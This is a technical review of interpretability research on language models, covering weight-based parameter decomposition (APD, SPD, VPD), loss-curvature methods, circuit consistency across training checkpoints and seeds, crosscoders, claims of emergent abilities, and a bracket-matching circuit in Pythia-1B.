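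The results depended heavily on the settings, and Braun and colleagues often needed extensive tuning to find the correct solution. For the five-feature model, they also had to change how they calculated contributions, which did not help elsewhere. They had less trouble with larger toy models. Researchers can tune the settings this way when they already know the correct solution, but they don't know it for a language model, so they need other evidence that a decomposition is right.

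### Rank-one parts and learned importance

APD is also expensive, because every part can be as large as the network. Splitting 100 million weights into 10,000 parts would mean training a trillion numbers. In 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey reduced this cost with Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one parts:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

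Part $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. For a 768-by-768 matrix, one part takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. There can be more parts than dimensions, so the method allows for superposition.

SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a second network, which learns the causal importance $g_c$ of each part on each input, from 0 to 1. During training, each part is multiplied by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, so a part with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on. The output has to stay nearly the same whatever numbers are drawn, and a penalty keeps the importances low. This is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant parts at once. If one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it. SPD should therefore assign both a high importance.

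The drawback is that a rank-one part belongs to a single matrix, so it can't span layers as an APD part can. Researchers have to join several parts to recover a mechanism that spans layers.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained on a task that requires an induction circuit. The method found one part in each query and key matrix and one in the first value matrix. In the second value matrix, which copies the token's identity, it found eleven parts, about five of which were active on a typical copied token. Christensen and Smith think that one direction can't distinguish all 128 possible tokens. The method therefore used eleven parts for copying a token, which a person would count as one operation. The decomposed model's outputs were almost identical to the original's. Its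 attention patterns were also nearly the same in the second layer (a divergence of 0.002), but differed more in the first (0.385).

They also decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing one or two rank-one directions in the first MLP made the model much less likely to name the right sport. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. These parts are narrow, like many SAE features, but each describes a step from an athlete to a sport rather than just the presence of the athlete's name.

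### Decomposing a whole language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published the first decomposition of a full language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They used adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a successor to SPD that tries random strengths for the unimportant parts and also searches for the combination of strengths that does the most damage. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, including the token embeddings, which they left whole. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available parts ended up in use, and an average of 205 were active at each token position.

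VPD seems to avoid the feature splitting that affects SAEs. If it split one mechanism into many specialised versions and marked only one as important at a time, the search could switch on the others and distort the output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training decompositions with between half and four times as many available parts. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a different count from the one that gave 10,000), while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

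The parts themselves vary between seeds, even though their number is stable. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that when researchers decomposed this model from different seeds, the best matches between parts had average cosine similarities of only 0.51 for the reading directions and 0.48 for the writing directions. Random directions would be less similar than this, but many parts clearly had no close counterpart.

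The decomposition is also only approximate. Using just the parts marked as important raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A 20-step search for damaging combinations changed the predictions moderately (a divergence of 0.83), while a 160-step search ruined them (25.3). Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but then someone has to decide how thorough the search should be, and that choice affects which parts count as important.

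They also compared VPD with transcoders on the model's MLPs. VPD lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but this clear lead disappeared when the objectives were matched. VPD's parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, once the researchers ignored activity with very low importance.

### Parts that span attention heads

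In each attention layer, the query matrices of all the heads form one large matrix, and so do the key matrices, so a rank-one part can cover several heads, and most do. In the second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and most of the other five also attend to it to some degree. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query part and one key part, both active on nearly every token. Together, they add the most to the attention score at recent positions. Ablating the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them strongly, while ablating other query parts had no noticeable effect.

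This pair is larger than a head in one sense, and it predicts what an ablation will do. But the method may favour such parts. If six heads each respond to the same direction in the residual stream, one part covering all six counts once toward the sparsity penalty, while six separate parts count six times. The heads might therefore share a part because they read the same signal, without otherwise working together. Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence that these heads copy different information from the previous token. To help show whether the heads depend on each other, one could remove the part from one head at a time and compare the sum of the effects with the effect of removing it from all six at once.

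The query part also pairs with another key part, which is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words, to direct attention to the last boundary in the text. Explaining either behaviour therefore requires both the query part and the matching key part, and ablating the query part alone could disturb both behaviours.

Query and key parts help explain why a head attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. They are therefore a better candidate than any unmatched cluster of tokens for structure that the usual feature-based methods miss. However, the comparison with transcoders covered only the MLPs, and nobody tested whether a feature-based method designed for attention would have found the same structure in this model.

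Bushnaq and colleagues also traced circuits through the whole model. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Six parts are enough to raise this to 0.895. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the current position, and two respond to the verb by making a pronoun more likely. But when an adversarial search set the strengths of all the other parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit chosen to withstand such a search needed 150 parts, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. The six-part circuit leaves out whatever normally suppresses competing predictions.

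### Smaller targets and larger models

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey decompose only the parts that matter for chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large remainder. They also train on ordinary text so that the decomposed parts interfere with the model's processing of it as little as possible. Without the ordinary text, as when Christensen and Smith used only two sentences, the parts can be arbitrary in directions that the chosen inputs never use. In a direct comparison, ablating parts found without ordinary text badly damaged the model's performance on unrelated text.

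On the same 67-million-parameter model, they targeted the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers usually complete with "np" and "pd". Two random seeds gave closely matching parts, though what the query and key parts wrote matched somewhat less well. Decomposing with both prompts together gave 77 parts, and 69 of them strongly matched a part found using either prompt alone.

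Vigouroux and Sharkey's best test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. They chose two pairs of parts, one specific to each prompt, and swapped the directions in which those parts write. They predicted that the model would then import numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np", and it did, with almost no effect on other text. The training procedure never rewarded this result, and they tried the swap only on these two pairs, so they did not pick a success from many attempts. But the mechanism they rewired is a memorised association, much narrower than an induction circuit.

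For larger models, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each weight part to an activation feature. An SAE-like encoder decides which features are active, and each feature switches one rank-one part on or off. The parts have to reproduce the output of the matrix they came from, instead of the output of the whole model. To measure interpretability, Cao and colleagues had a language model pick out, from five texts, the one on which a part was not active, so guessing gives 0.20. On one matrix from Qwen-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the new method scored 0.57 and VPD scored 0.22. They trained both methods themselves, on single matrices, so the comparison doesn't show how a well-tuned VPD of the whole model would do.

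They also decomposed all of GPT-2 small and looked for its known circuit for naming the recipient in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Some attention heads in that circuit keep the model from repeating the giver's name. Removing one query part and one key part from one of these heads largely suppressed its usual attention pattern. This adds detail to the circuit but doesn't reveal a new one.

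These parts can't be coarser than activation features, because the method pairs them one to one. Cao and colleagues also dropped two requirements, that the parts add up to the original weights and that they withstand arbitrary ablations, because these brought mixed or negative results. But those requirements were the main protection against feature splitting. The method therefore describes what weights do with features, and its parts may inherit the features' dependence on dictionary size and seed.

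### Using gradients and curvature directly

Other methods start from the loss landscape. One is Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, which Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey introduced in 2025. As Christensen and Smith describe it, the method uses the gradient, for each example, of a measure of how far the model's output is from a reference output. It learns a set of directions in weight space so that each example's gradient can be rebuilt by adding a few of them together.

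Suppose a network has four weights, and three examples have the gradients (2, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (2, 2, 3, −3). Each gradient is a weighted sum of the directions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1). The first example uses only the first direction, the second uses only the second, and the third uses both, at strengths 2 and 3. Clustering these gradients would put the third example in one group, while the decomposition shows that it uses two mechanisms. A direction can span layers, as the first does if the first two weights are in different layers, and it can have a rank higher than one.

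These parts could therefore be larger than SAE features. The method succeeded most clearly in toy models with known mechanisms, although Chrisman and colleagues also applied it to a real transformer. But a direction that reconstructs gradients well may not predict the effect of removing the whole mechanism, which is a much larger change to the weights than the small changes gradients describe.

Earlier work tried to use the freedom in the weights that the LLC measures. For instance, when two activations are always equal, raising the weight on one and lowering the weight on the other by the same amount doesn't change the output. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues argued in 2024 that this freedom hides a network's structure, and that a description without it should be easier to interpret. They also argued that networks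 made of separate modules are likely to have more of this freedom.

A companion paper from the same year, *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned this idea into a practical method. The method discards activation directions that don't matter for later computation, then rotates the rest to line up with the singular vectors of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in one layer affect the next. The resulting directions interacted more sparsely than principal components on modular addition and on a small image classifier, but the method didn't substantially improve sparsity or interpretability on language models. One likely reason is that a basis can't have more directions than the space has dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition. The method's units are also activation directions, so they are an alternative to SAE features and are no larger than them.

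In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues used loss curvature to separate memorised text from more general computation. Their method averages curvature over many examples. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 1 along a general-purpose weight direction on each of 1,000 examples, while along another direction it has a curvature of 100 on one memorised example and 0 on the others. The averages are 1 and 0.1, so the memorised direction looks flatter even though it matters a great deal for one example.

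One method splits weight matrices into rank-one pieces, orders them by an approximation to the Fisher information, and removes those along which the loss is flattest. The edited language models recited much less memorised text and largely kept their ability to reason logically and find facts in a given passage, but they became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts. The method therefore separates widely shared weight directions from narrowly used ones, which isn't quite the same as separating what is general from what is memorised. Each group contains a great many directions, so it is a far larger unit than an SAE feature. The groups are higher-level mainly in the sense that they are coarser, since the method doesn't identify which directions within a group work together.

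### Grouping rank-one parts into a mechanism

To explain a whole operation, such as copying a token, researchers have to decide which rank-one parts belong together. APD was supposed to do this during training, but SPD left it for later. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues give an explicit method based on minimum description length, the principle that the best description of data is the shortest.

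In a simplified version of the trade-off, naming each active group on an input takes 10 bits, plus 10 bits for each rank-one part in the group. Suppose parts A and B are needed together on 90 inputs, and each is needed alone on 5 more. Keeping them separate uses 190 × 20 = 3,800 bits, while grouping them uses 100 × 30 = 3,000, so the rule merges them. If they are needed together on only 5 inputs, A alone on 45 and B alone on 50, keeping them separate uses 105 × 20 = 2,100 bits and grouping them still uses 3,000, so the rule keeps them separate.

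A rule like this groups parts that the model needs on the same inputs. This is better evidence that the parts do the same job than their being active on the same inputs, but two parts can be needed together and still do different jobs. The query and key parts for attending to the previous token are needed almost everywhere, so the rule would tend to merge them with any other part that is always needed, whatever that part does. The rule also can't put the query part in two groups, although that part serves two behaviours.

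Bushnaq and colleagues point out that, during training, rank-one parts have to withstand every combination of ablations, including some that remove only half of a mechanism. This is a stricter requirement than letting the search switch whole mechanisms on and off, and it makes training harder. How to define simplicity is also unresolved, because rank depends on how a computation is divided into layers. Braun and colleagues speculate that a version of the LLC for selected weights might give a measure that doesn't depend on this division.

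The grouping step has a proposed procedure but little evidence behind it so far. Bushnaq and colleagues found most parts interpretable without grouping and rarely used it, so their main results concern individual parts, pairs and hand-traced paths. Researchers could test the step by clustering two decompositions of the same model from different seeds. If the groups matched where the individual parts did not, that would strengthen the case that the groups are the model's own mechanisms. Something similar sometimes happens with SAEs, where groups of unstable features cover the same subspace. Researchers could then ablate each whole group and check whether the damage occurs where they predicted.

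## Consistency across checkpoints, seeds and model sizes

If two decompositions of the same model give matching groups of parts, the groups are less likely to be accidents of one random initialization. Researchers can also look for a unit at later checkpoints, in models trained from other seeds, and in models of other sizes. People call all of these checks consistency, but each guards against a different mistake.

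| Where the unit reappears | What this makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoints of one run | The unit was a passing state of the weights | Other runs may never form it |
| Models trained from other seeds | The unit depended on one starting point and data order | The shared training text may explain the agreement |
| Models of other sizes | The unit exists only at one size | The shared text may explain it, and larger models may divide the job differently |
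| The same model under another method | The first method created the unit | Both methods may have the same bias |

Agreement between checkpoints is the easiest to get, because each checkpoint develops from the one before. Even a head that the model never uses can keep the same attention pattern for thousands of steps. Agreement between seeds is harder to get, but the susceptibility analysis achieved it, picking out the induction circuit's heads in four training runs. The poor overlap between SAEs with different seeds is a separate result, because those SAEs were trained on the same language model and differed only in their random initialization.

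### When the data alone produce agreement

A method may find the same groups in models trained on the same text because the groups reflect patterns in that text, even if they reveal nothing about how the models work inside.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, show how strong this effect can be. They studied transformers with attention but no MLPs, trained from small random weights, and derived formulas for the weights early in training. After $s$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the matrix that produces the logits is approximately

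$$W_O \approx s\eta\,\bar{B}, \qquad \bar{B}_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|V|},$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of token $i$, $P(j \mid i)$ is how often token $j$ follows it, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose there are four tokens, "cat" makes up 20% of the text, and "sat" follows it half the time. The entry for this pair in $\bar{B}$ is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.2/4 = 0.05.

The formula includes neither the seed nor the number of layers. Two models of different sizes and seeds would therefore link the same tokens in almost the same way, just because they were trained on the same corpus. The proof covers only the start of training, but Im and colleagues found that the learned weights stayed close to the formulas past that point.

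In most comparisons between Pythia models, similarities could come from the training data the models share. This applies to the token clusters from Pythia-14M that persist in larger models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) provides another example. It reports that attention heads that may help distinguish the senses of ambiguous words began to form at similar times in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. The shared data could explain the similar timing, whether or not the heads help distinguish word senses.

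Three controls can help.

- Untrained networks: run the method on a copy with random weights. Any group that appears there comes from the text or the architecture, and not from anything the model learned. The interpretability scores of SAE features often fail this test.
- Shuffled data: train a model on documents whose tokens are in random order. Word frequencies and topics survive, but sequences don't. A method that still reports an induction circuit in this model is wrong.
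- A changed data distribution: alter one pattern in the training data and predict which unit will change and which will not. The list-sorting transformers are a small example, since their heads divided the work differently when the gaps between numbers shrank.

A real unit may depend on the data too, since training on the data produces it. The controls are meant to show that the method's result depends on the trained weights and changes when the model has learned something different. The untrained copy takes by far the least compute of the three, because the other two require new training runs.

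### The heads change while the job stays the same

The most useful study of circuits through training is an older paper, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024). It tracked the circuits for four simple tasks as Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters trained. At each checkpoint, it used a gradient-based search to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

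Attention heads with particular functions appeared after similar amounts of training at every model size. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and heads that copy a name into the answer emerged between 2 and 8 billion. But individual heads did not always keep the same function. In Pythia-160M, head 4:6 started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5:9 was the model's main successor head, a type of head that makes the model more likely to predict the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behaviour near the end of training, just as head 11:0 was gaining it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same.

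Tigges and colleagues used the task of naming the recipient to test whether the algorithm had also changed. The circuit in Pythia-160M completes "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" in three steps.

1. Induction heads detect that "Kristi" has already occurred.
2. A second group of heads passes on which name is the repeated one and where it stands.
3. Name-mover heads use this to attend to "Juana" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "Kristi".

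At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how much of the effect went through each step. For example, if cutting off the second group of heads from the name-movers lowers the lead of "Juana" by 1.5, and cutting off all earlier heads lowers it by 2, the score is 75%. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The scores did not change dramatically when different heads took over a step. Models up to 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results, although the larger ones also used heads that detect duplicate tokens directly.

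The claim is narrower than "the algorithm never changes", because the measurements began only once every type of head was present and tested for the steps found at the end of training. If a score is 60%, something else accounts for the other 40%, and that part could have changed unnoticed. Each model size also had only one training run. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn common tasks first and that all Pythia models saw the same tasks equally often, which would explain the similar timing without any deeper similarity.

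Still, given this result, I think the consistency of a functional unit should be scored by its effect rather than by which heads it contains. Suppose heads A, B and C copy the name at one checkpoint, and A, D and E copy it at a later one. If ablating the current group removes 3 of a lead of 4 at both checkpoints, the unit accounts for 75% of the lead each time. Scoring by shared heads would give an overlap of only 20%, one head out of five, and make the unit seem to have mostly disappeared. Between seeds, scoring by shared heads is hardly an option, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so head 3 in one run has no particular relation to head 3 in another.

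Scoring by job can produce false positives. Pythia-160M has 144 heads, and some will pass almost any loose test, so the usual checks against random groups and an untrained copy of the model are needed here too.

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how often similar attention heads form in different copies of a model. They trained 50 copies of each of their smaller designs and five copies of each version of GPT-2 small. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of every other copy, then averaged the similarities. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average was about 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models.

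Part of the dip may come from the scoring. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, while heads in the middle layers are more distinct. If all eight heads in a layer attend mostly to the previous token, each will closely match a head in any other copy of the model, so the layer will easily score high. An attention pattern also shows only where a head reads from, not what it copies.

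Two other results are harder to explain this way. Switching to AdamW, a common training algorithm that keeps weights smaller, made heads in the deeper models noticeably more stable and barely changed performance, so whether a head recurs depends partly on how the model is trained. The residual stream was also more similar across copies than the heads were. The two comparisons used different measures of similarity, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction fits the Pythia finding that different heads can write much the same information.

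### One dictionary for 32 checkpoints

Training a separate SAE at each checkpoint would give dictionaries that are hard to match. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one list of features for several sets of activations. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using activations from a middle layer:

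$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\theta} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\theta}\,a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{\theta}(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta} f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\theta}.$$

Here $a^{\theta}(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $\theta$, and $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero. All the checkpoints share the feature strengths $f(x)$, but each has its own decoder, so a feature can point in a different direction at each one. The sparsity penalty grows with the length of a feature's decoder vector, so training shrinks the vector at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help. The length therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint. If a feature has lengths of 0.02, 0.05, 0.7 and 1.0 at steps 0, 512, 2,000 and 143,000, it probably formed between steps 512 and 2,000. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect features from the activations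 at each checkpoint. The classifiers' errors fell as the vectors grew, with an average correlation of −0.87.

The crosscoder includes step 0, so the untrained network serves as a control. Some features existed in the random network, weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Their directions before and after that point were almost at right angles, and they rotated more gradually afterwards. Most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. That is nearly the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later.

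More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that links varied contexts), and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in timing. The order was clearer for known types of feature in Pythia-6.9B, where previous-token features appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000 and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000.

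These dates are surprisingly late, given that the induction heads Tigges and colleagues tracked in Pythia models emerged around step 1,000, at about 2.1 million tokens per step. The likely explanation is that one induction head can serve many features, some of which form long after the head does. When induction appears therefore depends on whether one dates the heads or the features.

Ge and colleagues used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on a task score, much as Marks and colleagues did for SAE features, then ablated the features with the largest estimated effects. On subject-verb agreement, induction and naming the recipient, removing a few tens of features disrupted performance, and keeping only a few tens restored it. For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns came first, followed by features for phrases such as "near the desk" and for where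 such phrases end. Three of these later features were each the most important at different points in training, so the features that matter most for a task can change, as heads can.

The shared strengths are computed from every checkpoint at once, so an ablation at step 1,000 removes a direction on inputs chosen partly using the final model's activations. This can show that the direction matters at step 1,000, but the early model's activations alone might not have revealed the feature.

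*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared three checkpoints at a time in three models with about 1 billion parameters: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then levelled off, but the features it relied on kept changing. For example, a feature for prepositions had 99% of its estimated effect at 286 billion tokens and almost none at 1 or 4 billion. Features for particular word fragments gave way to broader ones, such as nouns formed from verbs. In the multilingual BLOOM, features for single languages partly merged into features shared between languages.

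The three models had different training data, so a shared corpus can't explain the common trend toward abstraction. The evidence is weaker in other ways. People labelled the features, and Bayazit and colleagues note that their gradient-based estimates don't strictly guarantee causation. The later features are higher-level in that they are more abstract, but each is still a single feature.

These histories follow much the same order as the LLC curves of the 3-million-parameter transformer. Ge and colleagues found that Pythia's predictions first approached the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, before most features formed. The small model also began by learning which token follows which. In both models, previous-token structure then formed before induction. The order holds across the two methods and model sizes, but both models trained on text from the Pile, and induction heads need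 the previous-token marks, so that part of the order is expected.

The two methods differ more in what they identify at each point in training. An LLC curve is computed for a particular head, so it shows where something changed, but researchers need ablation to work out what the head does. A crosscoder feature comes with examples of the text that activates it, but it doesn't identify the heads that produce it. LLC curves can also show that a component's weights have become less constrained, as in the first-layer multigram heads, and the length of a decoder vector can't show this. But crosscoders currently give far more detail about what a model learned and when, and in much larger models.

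### Does a sudden change mark a new unit?

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained an SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applied it to earlier checkpoints, using exam questions from many subjects. The share of active concepts changed very abruptly, falling by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000 and then rising by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. Across model sizes, the share rose by 92.9 points between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

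The method could produce much of this jump. The SAE allowed only one active feature per question, the one with the highest reading. Suppose the reading for genetics rises smoothly from 0.50 to 0.60 while a rival stays at 0.55. The genetics feature then switches abruptly from off to on. The SAE's directions also come only from the final model, and Ge and colleagues found that directions rotate during training, so a concept may be present early and still go uncounted. Small models may really lack some academic concepts, but these curves can't show how much of the jump is real.

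Test scores can create jumps in a similar way. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, its chance of getting a ten-token answer completely right is $p^{10}$. This chance rises from 0.1% when $p$ is 0.5 to 11% when $p$ is 0.8 and 60% when $p$ is 0.95. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that the choice of metric may explain why large models' abilities seem to appear suddenly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using continuous scores, separating easy from hard cases, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump.

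Some jumps pass these checks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes sudden gains in factual knowledge that also show up in the validation loss, which is continuous. The induction transition is another example. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that in-context learning lowers the loss by under 0.15 nats before the transition and by about 0.4 nats after it.

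Reporting only one run per model size can also create a jump in scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that on some tasks, runs with different seeds either succeed or fail, with few in between. Suppose successful runs score 95% and failed ones 5%. If 40% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at a larger one, the average score rises from 41% to 59%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 95%. Comparing a single run at each size will often show that jump.

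*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined the internals of such runs, with ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Within a run, capabilities appeared sharply, at times that varied with the seed. The jumps came when the model learned attention patterns that the task needs. A jump that coincides with such learning is better evidence for a new unit than a jump in accuracy alone, because it ties the change to something specific in the model.

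A model can learn skills suddenly even when its loss curve is smooth. If it learns 100 skills at different times, and each lowers the loss by 1 on 1% of tokens, each step lowers the average loss by only 0.01. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for these steps with POLCA, a method that splits changes in the loss along different directions in weight space, then groups examples whose losses change together during training. On synthetic arithmetic and English text, it recovered groups that correspond to interpretable gains in ability. Like the loss kernel, it groups inputs rather than components.

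Even a real jump may involve many units at once. Thousands of Pythia's features begin to form around step 1,000, and most of them surely serve different functions. Forming at the same time is therefore weak evidence that parts work together, at least within one run.

Training several seeds gives a better test of whether two heads are connected. If head A forms at steps 2,000, 5,000 and 9,000 in three runs, and head B forms at steps 2,100, 5,200 and 9,100, the two are probably connected. A head that forms at step 2,000 in every run is at most a precondition for A. Researchers can already make this comparison with the Pythia models that have ten seeds per size. They would also need to ablate the two heads jointly, because heads could form at about the same time if both depend on a third.

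## Testing loss geometry against a known circuit in Pythia-1B

To test whether loss geometry can reveal functional units, researchers need a model in which they have already identified one by another method. Ablation had identified the heads' functions in the 3-million-parameter transformer, but the larger Pythia models had LLC estimates and no known circuit to compare them with. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) used interventions alone to find a circuit for matching brackets in Pythia-1B. They then measured the loss geometry of all 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) at all 154 checkpoints.

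### The bracket task

Each input is a string of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", with up to four types of bracket and a depth of at most 16. A closing bracket must match the most recent open bracket. An algorithm can keep track of the open brackets with a stack, a list that gains an item at each opening bracket and loses its latest item at each closing one. After "( [ ] [", the stack holds "(" and "[", so the next closing bracket must be "]". Researchers know what to look for in the network because the algorithm determines the stack's exact contents at every position.

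Pythia-1B picks the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which would usually have been valid too. When only the four closing brackets are compared, it ranks the correct one first 86% of the time. It learned this skill gradually, so the test doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability.

### Five stages and 26 components

Ji and colleagues zero-ablated each component, then searched for a set of components that could restore 80% of the correct closing bracket's lead over a wrong one. They assigned roles using attention patterns, path patching and probes, which are linear maps trained to read a variable from the activations.

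| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 |
| Update the stack | The MLPs of layers 1–5 and three heads in layers 1 and 2 |
| Read which type of bracket to close | Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 |
| Turn that type into a closing bracket | The MLP of layer 11 |
| Shape the final prediction | The MLPs of layers 13–15 |

The best evidence for the circuit comes from removing information about the stack from the second stage's outputs. Removing a 24-dimensional subspace fitted to the stack's contents from the outputs of that stage's eight components lowered accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. In a similar test, removing a three-dimensional subspace for the answer from 15 later components lowered accuracy to 39.3%, while removing random subspaces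 left it above 60%.

These tests used held-out strings and controls of equal size, but the controls were random directions within the chosen components rather than random groups of components. The tests also used only the final checkpoint, although the circuit changes during training. On strings with two types of bracket, head 7:4 helps at step 1,000, but ablating it at the end of training slightly improves the score. The number of components needed to recover 80% of the lead falls from 24 to 13 over the same period. Treating the 26 components as one fixed group at every checkpoint is therefore an approximation.

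### Trace, count, gain and quartic term

All the geometric measurements start from the same question: if one component's weights change by $u$, how far do the model's predictions move? Ji and colleagues measure each weight's change relative to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. They measure the resulting change in predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions stay the same. If the changes are random, with standard deviation $r$, the average divergence is

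$$\mathbb{E}\,K = r^2 A + r^4 B + \cdots$$

The Fisher trace $A$ is half the sum of the eigenvalues $\mu_i$ of the Fisher information matrix, each of which is the curvature in one direction. The quartic coefficient $B$ describes how the divergence departs from a parabola as the changes get larger.

The LLC estimate uses the same curvatures differently. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the earlier formula for one weight becomes a sum over directions,

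$$q = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + 1/(\tau r^2)},$$

where $\tau$ is the inverse temperature and $1/r^2$ is the strength of localisation. When $\tau r^2$ is small, $q$ is just the Fisher trace multiplied by a constant. When it is large, each direction with a curvature well above $1/(\tau r^2)$ adds about one half, so $q$ becomes a count of constrained directions.

For example, take a component with two weights and set $\tau r^2$ to 1.

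| | Curvatures | Fisher trace | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 and 0 | 50 | 0.50 |
| The first direction becomes steeper | 400 and 0 | 200 | 0.50 |
| The second direction becomes constrained | 100 and 100 | 100 | 0.99 |

If both weights have a trained value of 1, setting them to zero raises this quadratic loss by the Fisher trace. The component's ablation effect can therefore quadruple while the count stays the same.

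The gain Fisher, $F_{gg}$, measures the effect of multiplying a component's whole output by $1+g$. For small $g$, the resulting divergence is about $\tfrac12 g^2F_{gg}$. Setting $g=-1$ is zero ablation, so using the gain Fisher is close to extrapolating from a very mild ablation.

Ji and colleagues kept their random changes to a region where the model's predictions barely change. They counted a random draw only if the divergence was at most 0.02 nats, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, and the loss and weights also stayed within set limits. Draws with $r=0.025$ almost always passed. At $r=0.2$, every draw passed for only about half of the component-checkpoint pairs they tested.

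Inside this region, the quartic term contributed little to the LLC estimate, typically 0.03% at $\tau r^2=10^4$. For single components on this task, the estimate therefore revealed almost none of the structure beyond curvature that researchers hope singular learning theory can capture.

### One component at a time

For each component, Ji and colleagues compared how the Fisher trace and the effect of zero ablation changed between neighbouring checkpoints. They ranked both sets of changes, removed what they could predict from the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, and correlated what remained. The correlation was positive for 97% of the 144 components, with a median of 0.51. The median was 0.56 for the circuit's components and 0.49 for the others.

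Most of this agreement comes from a trend shared across the model. Replacing a component's own ablation effects with the median effects of all components gives a correlation of 0.50, almost the same as before. Using the effects of another component chosen at random gives 0.26. The Fisher traces of nearly all components fall early in training and rise again late, so we can infer little about a particular component from a rise in its trace.

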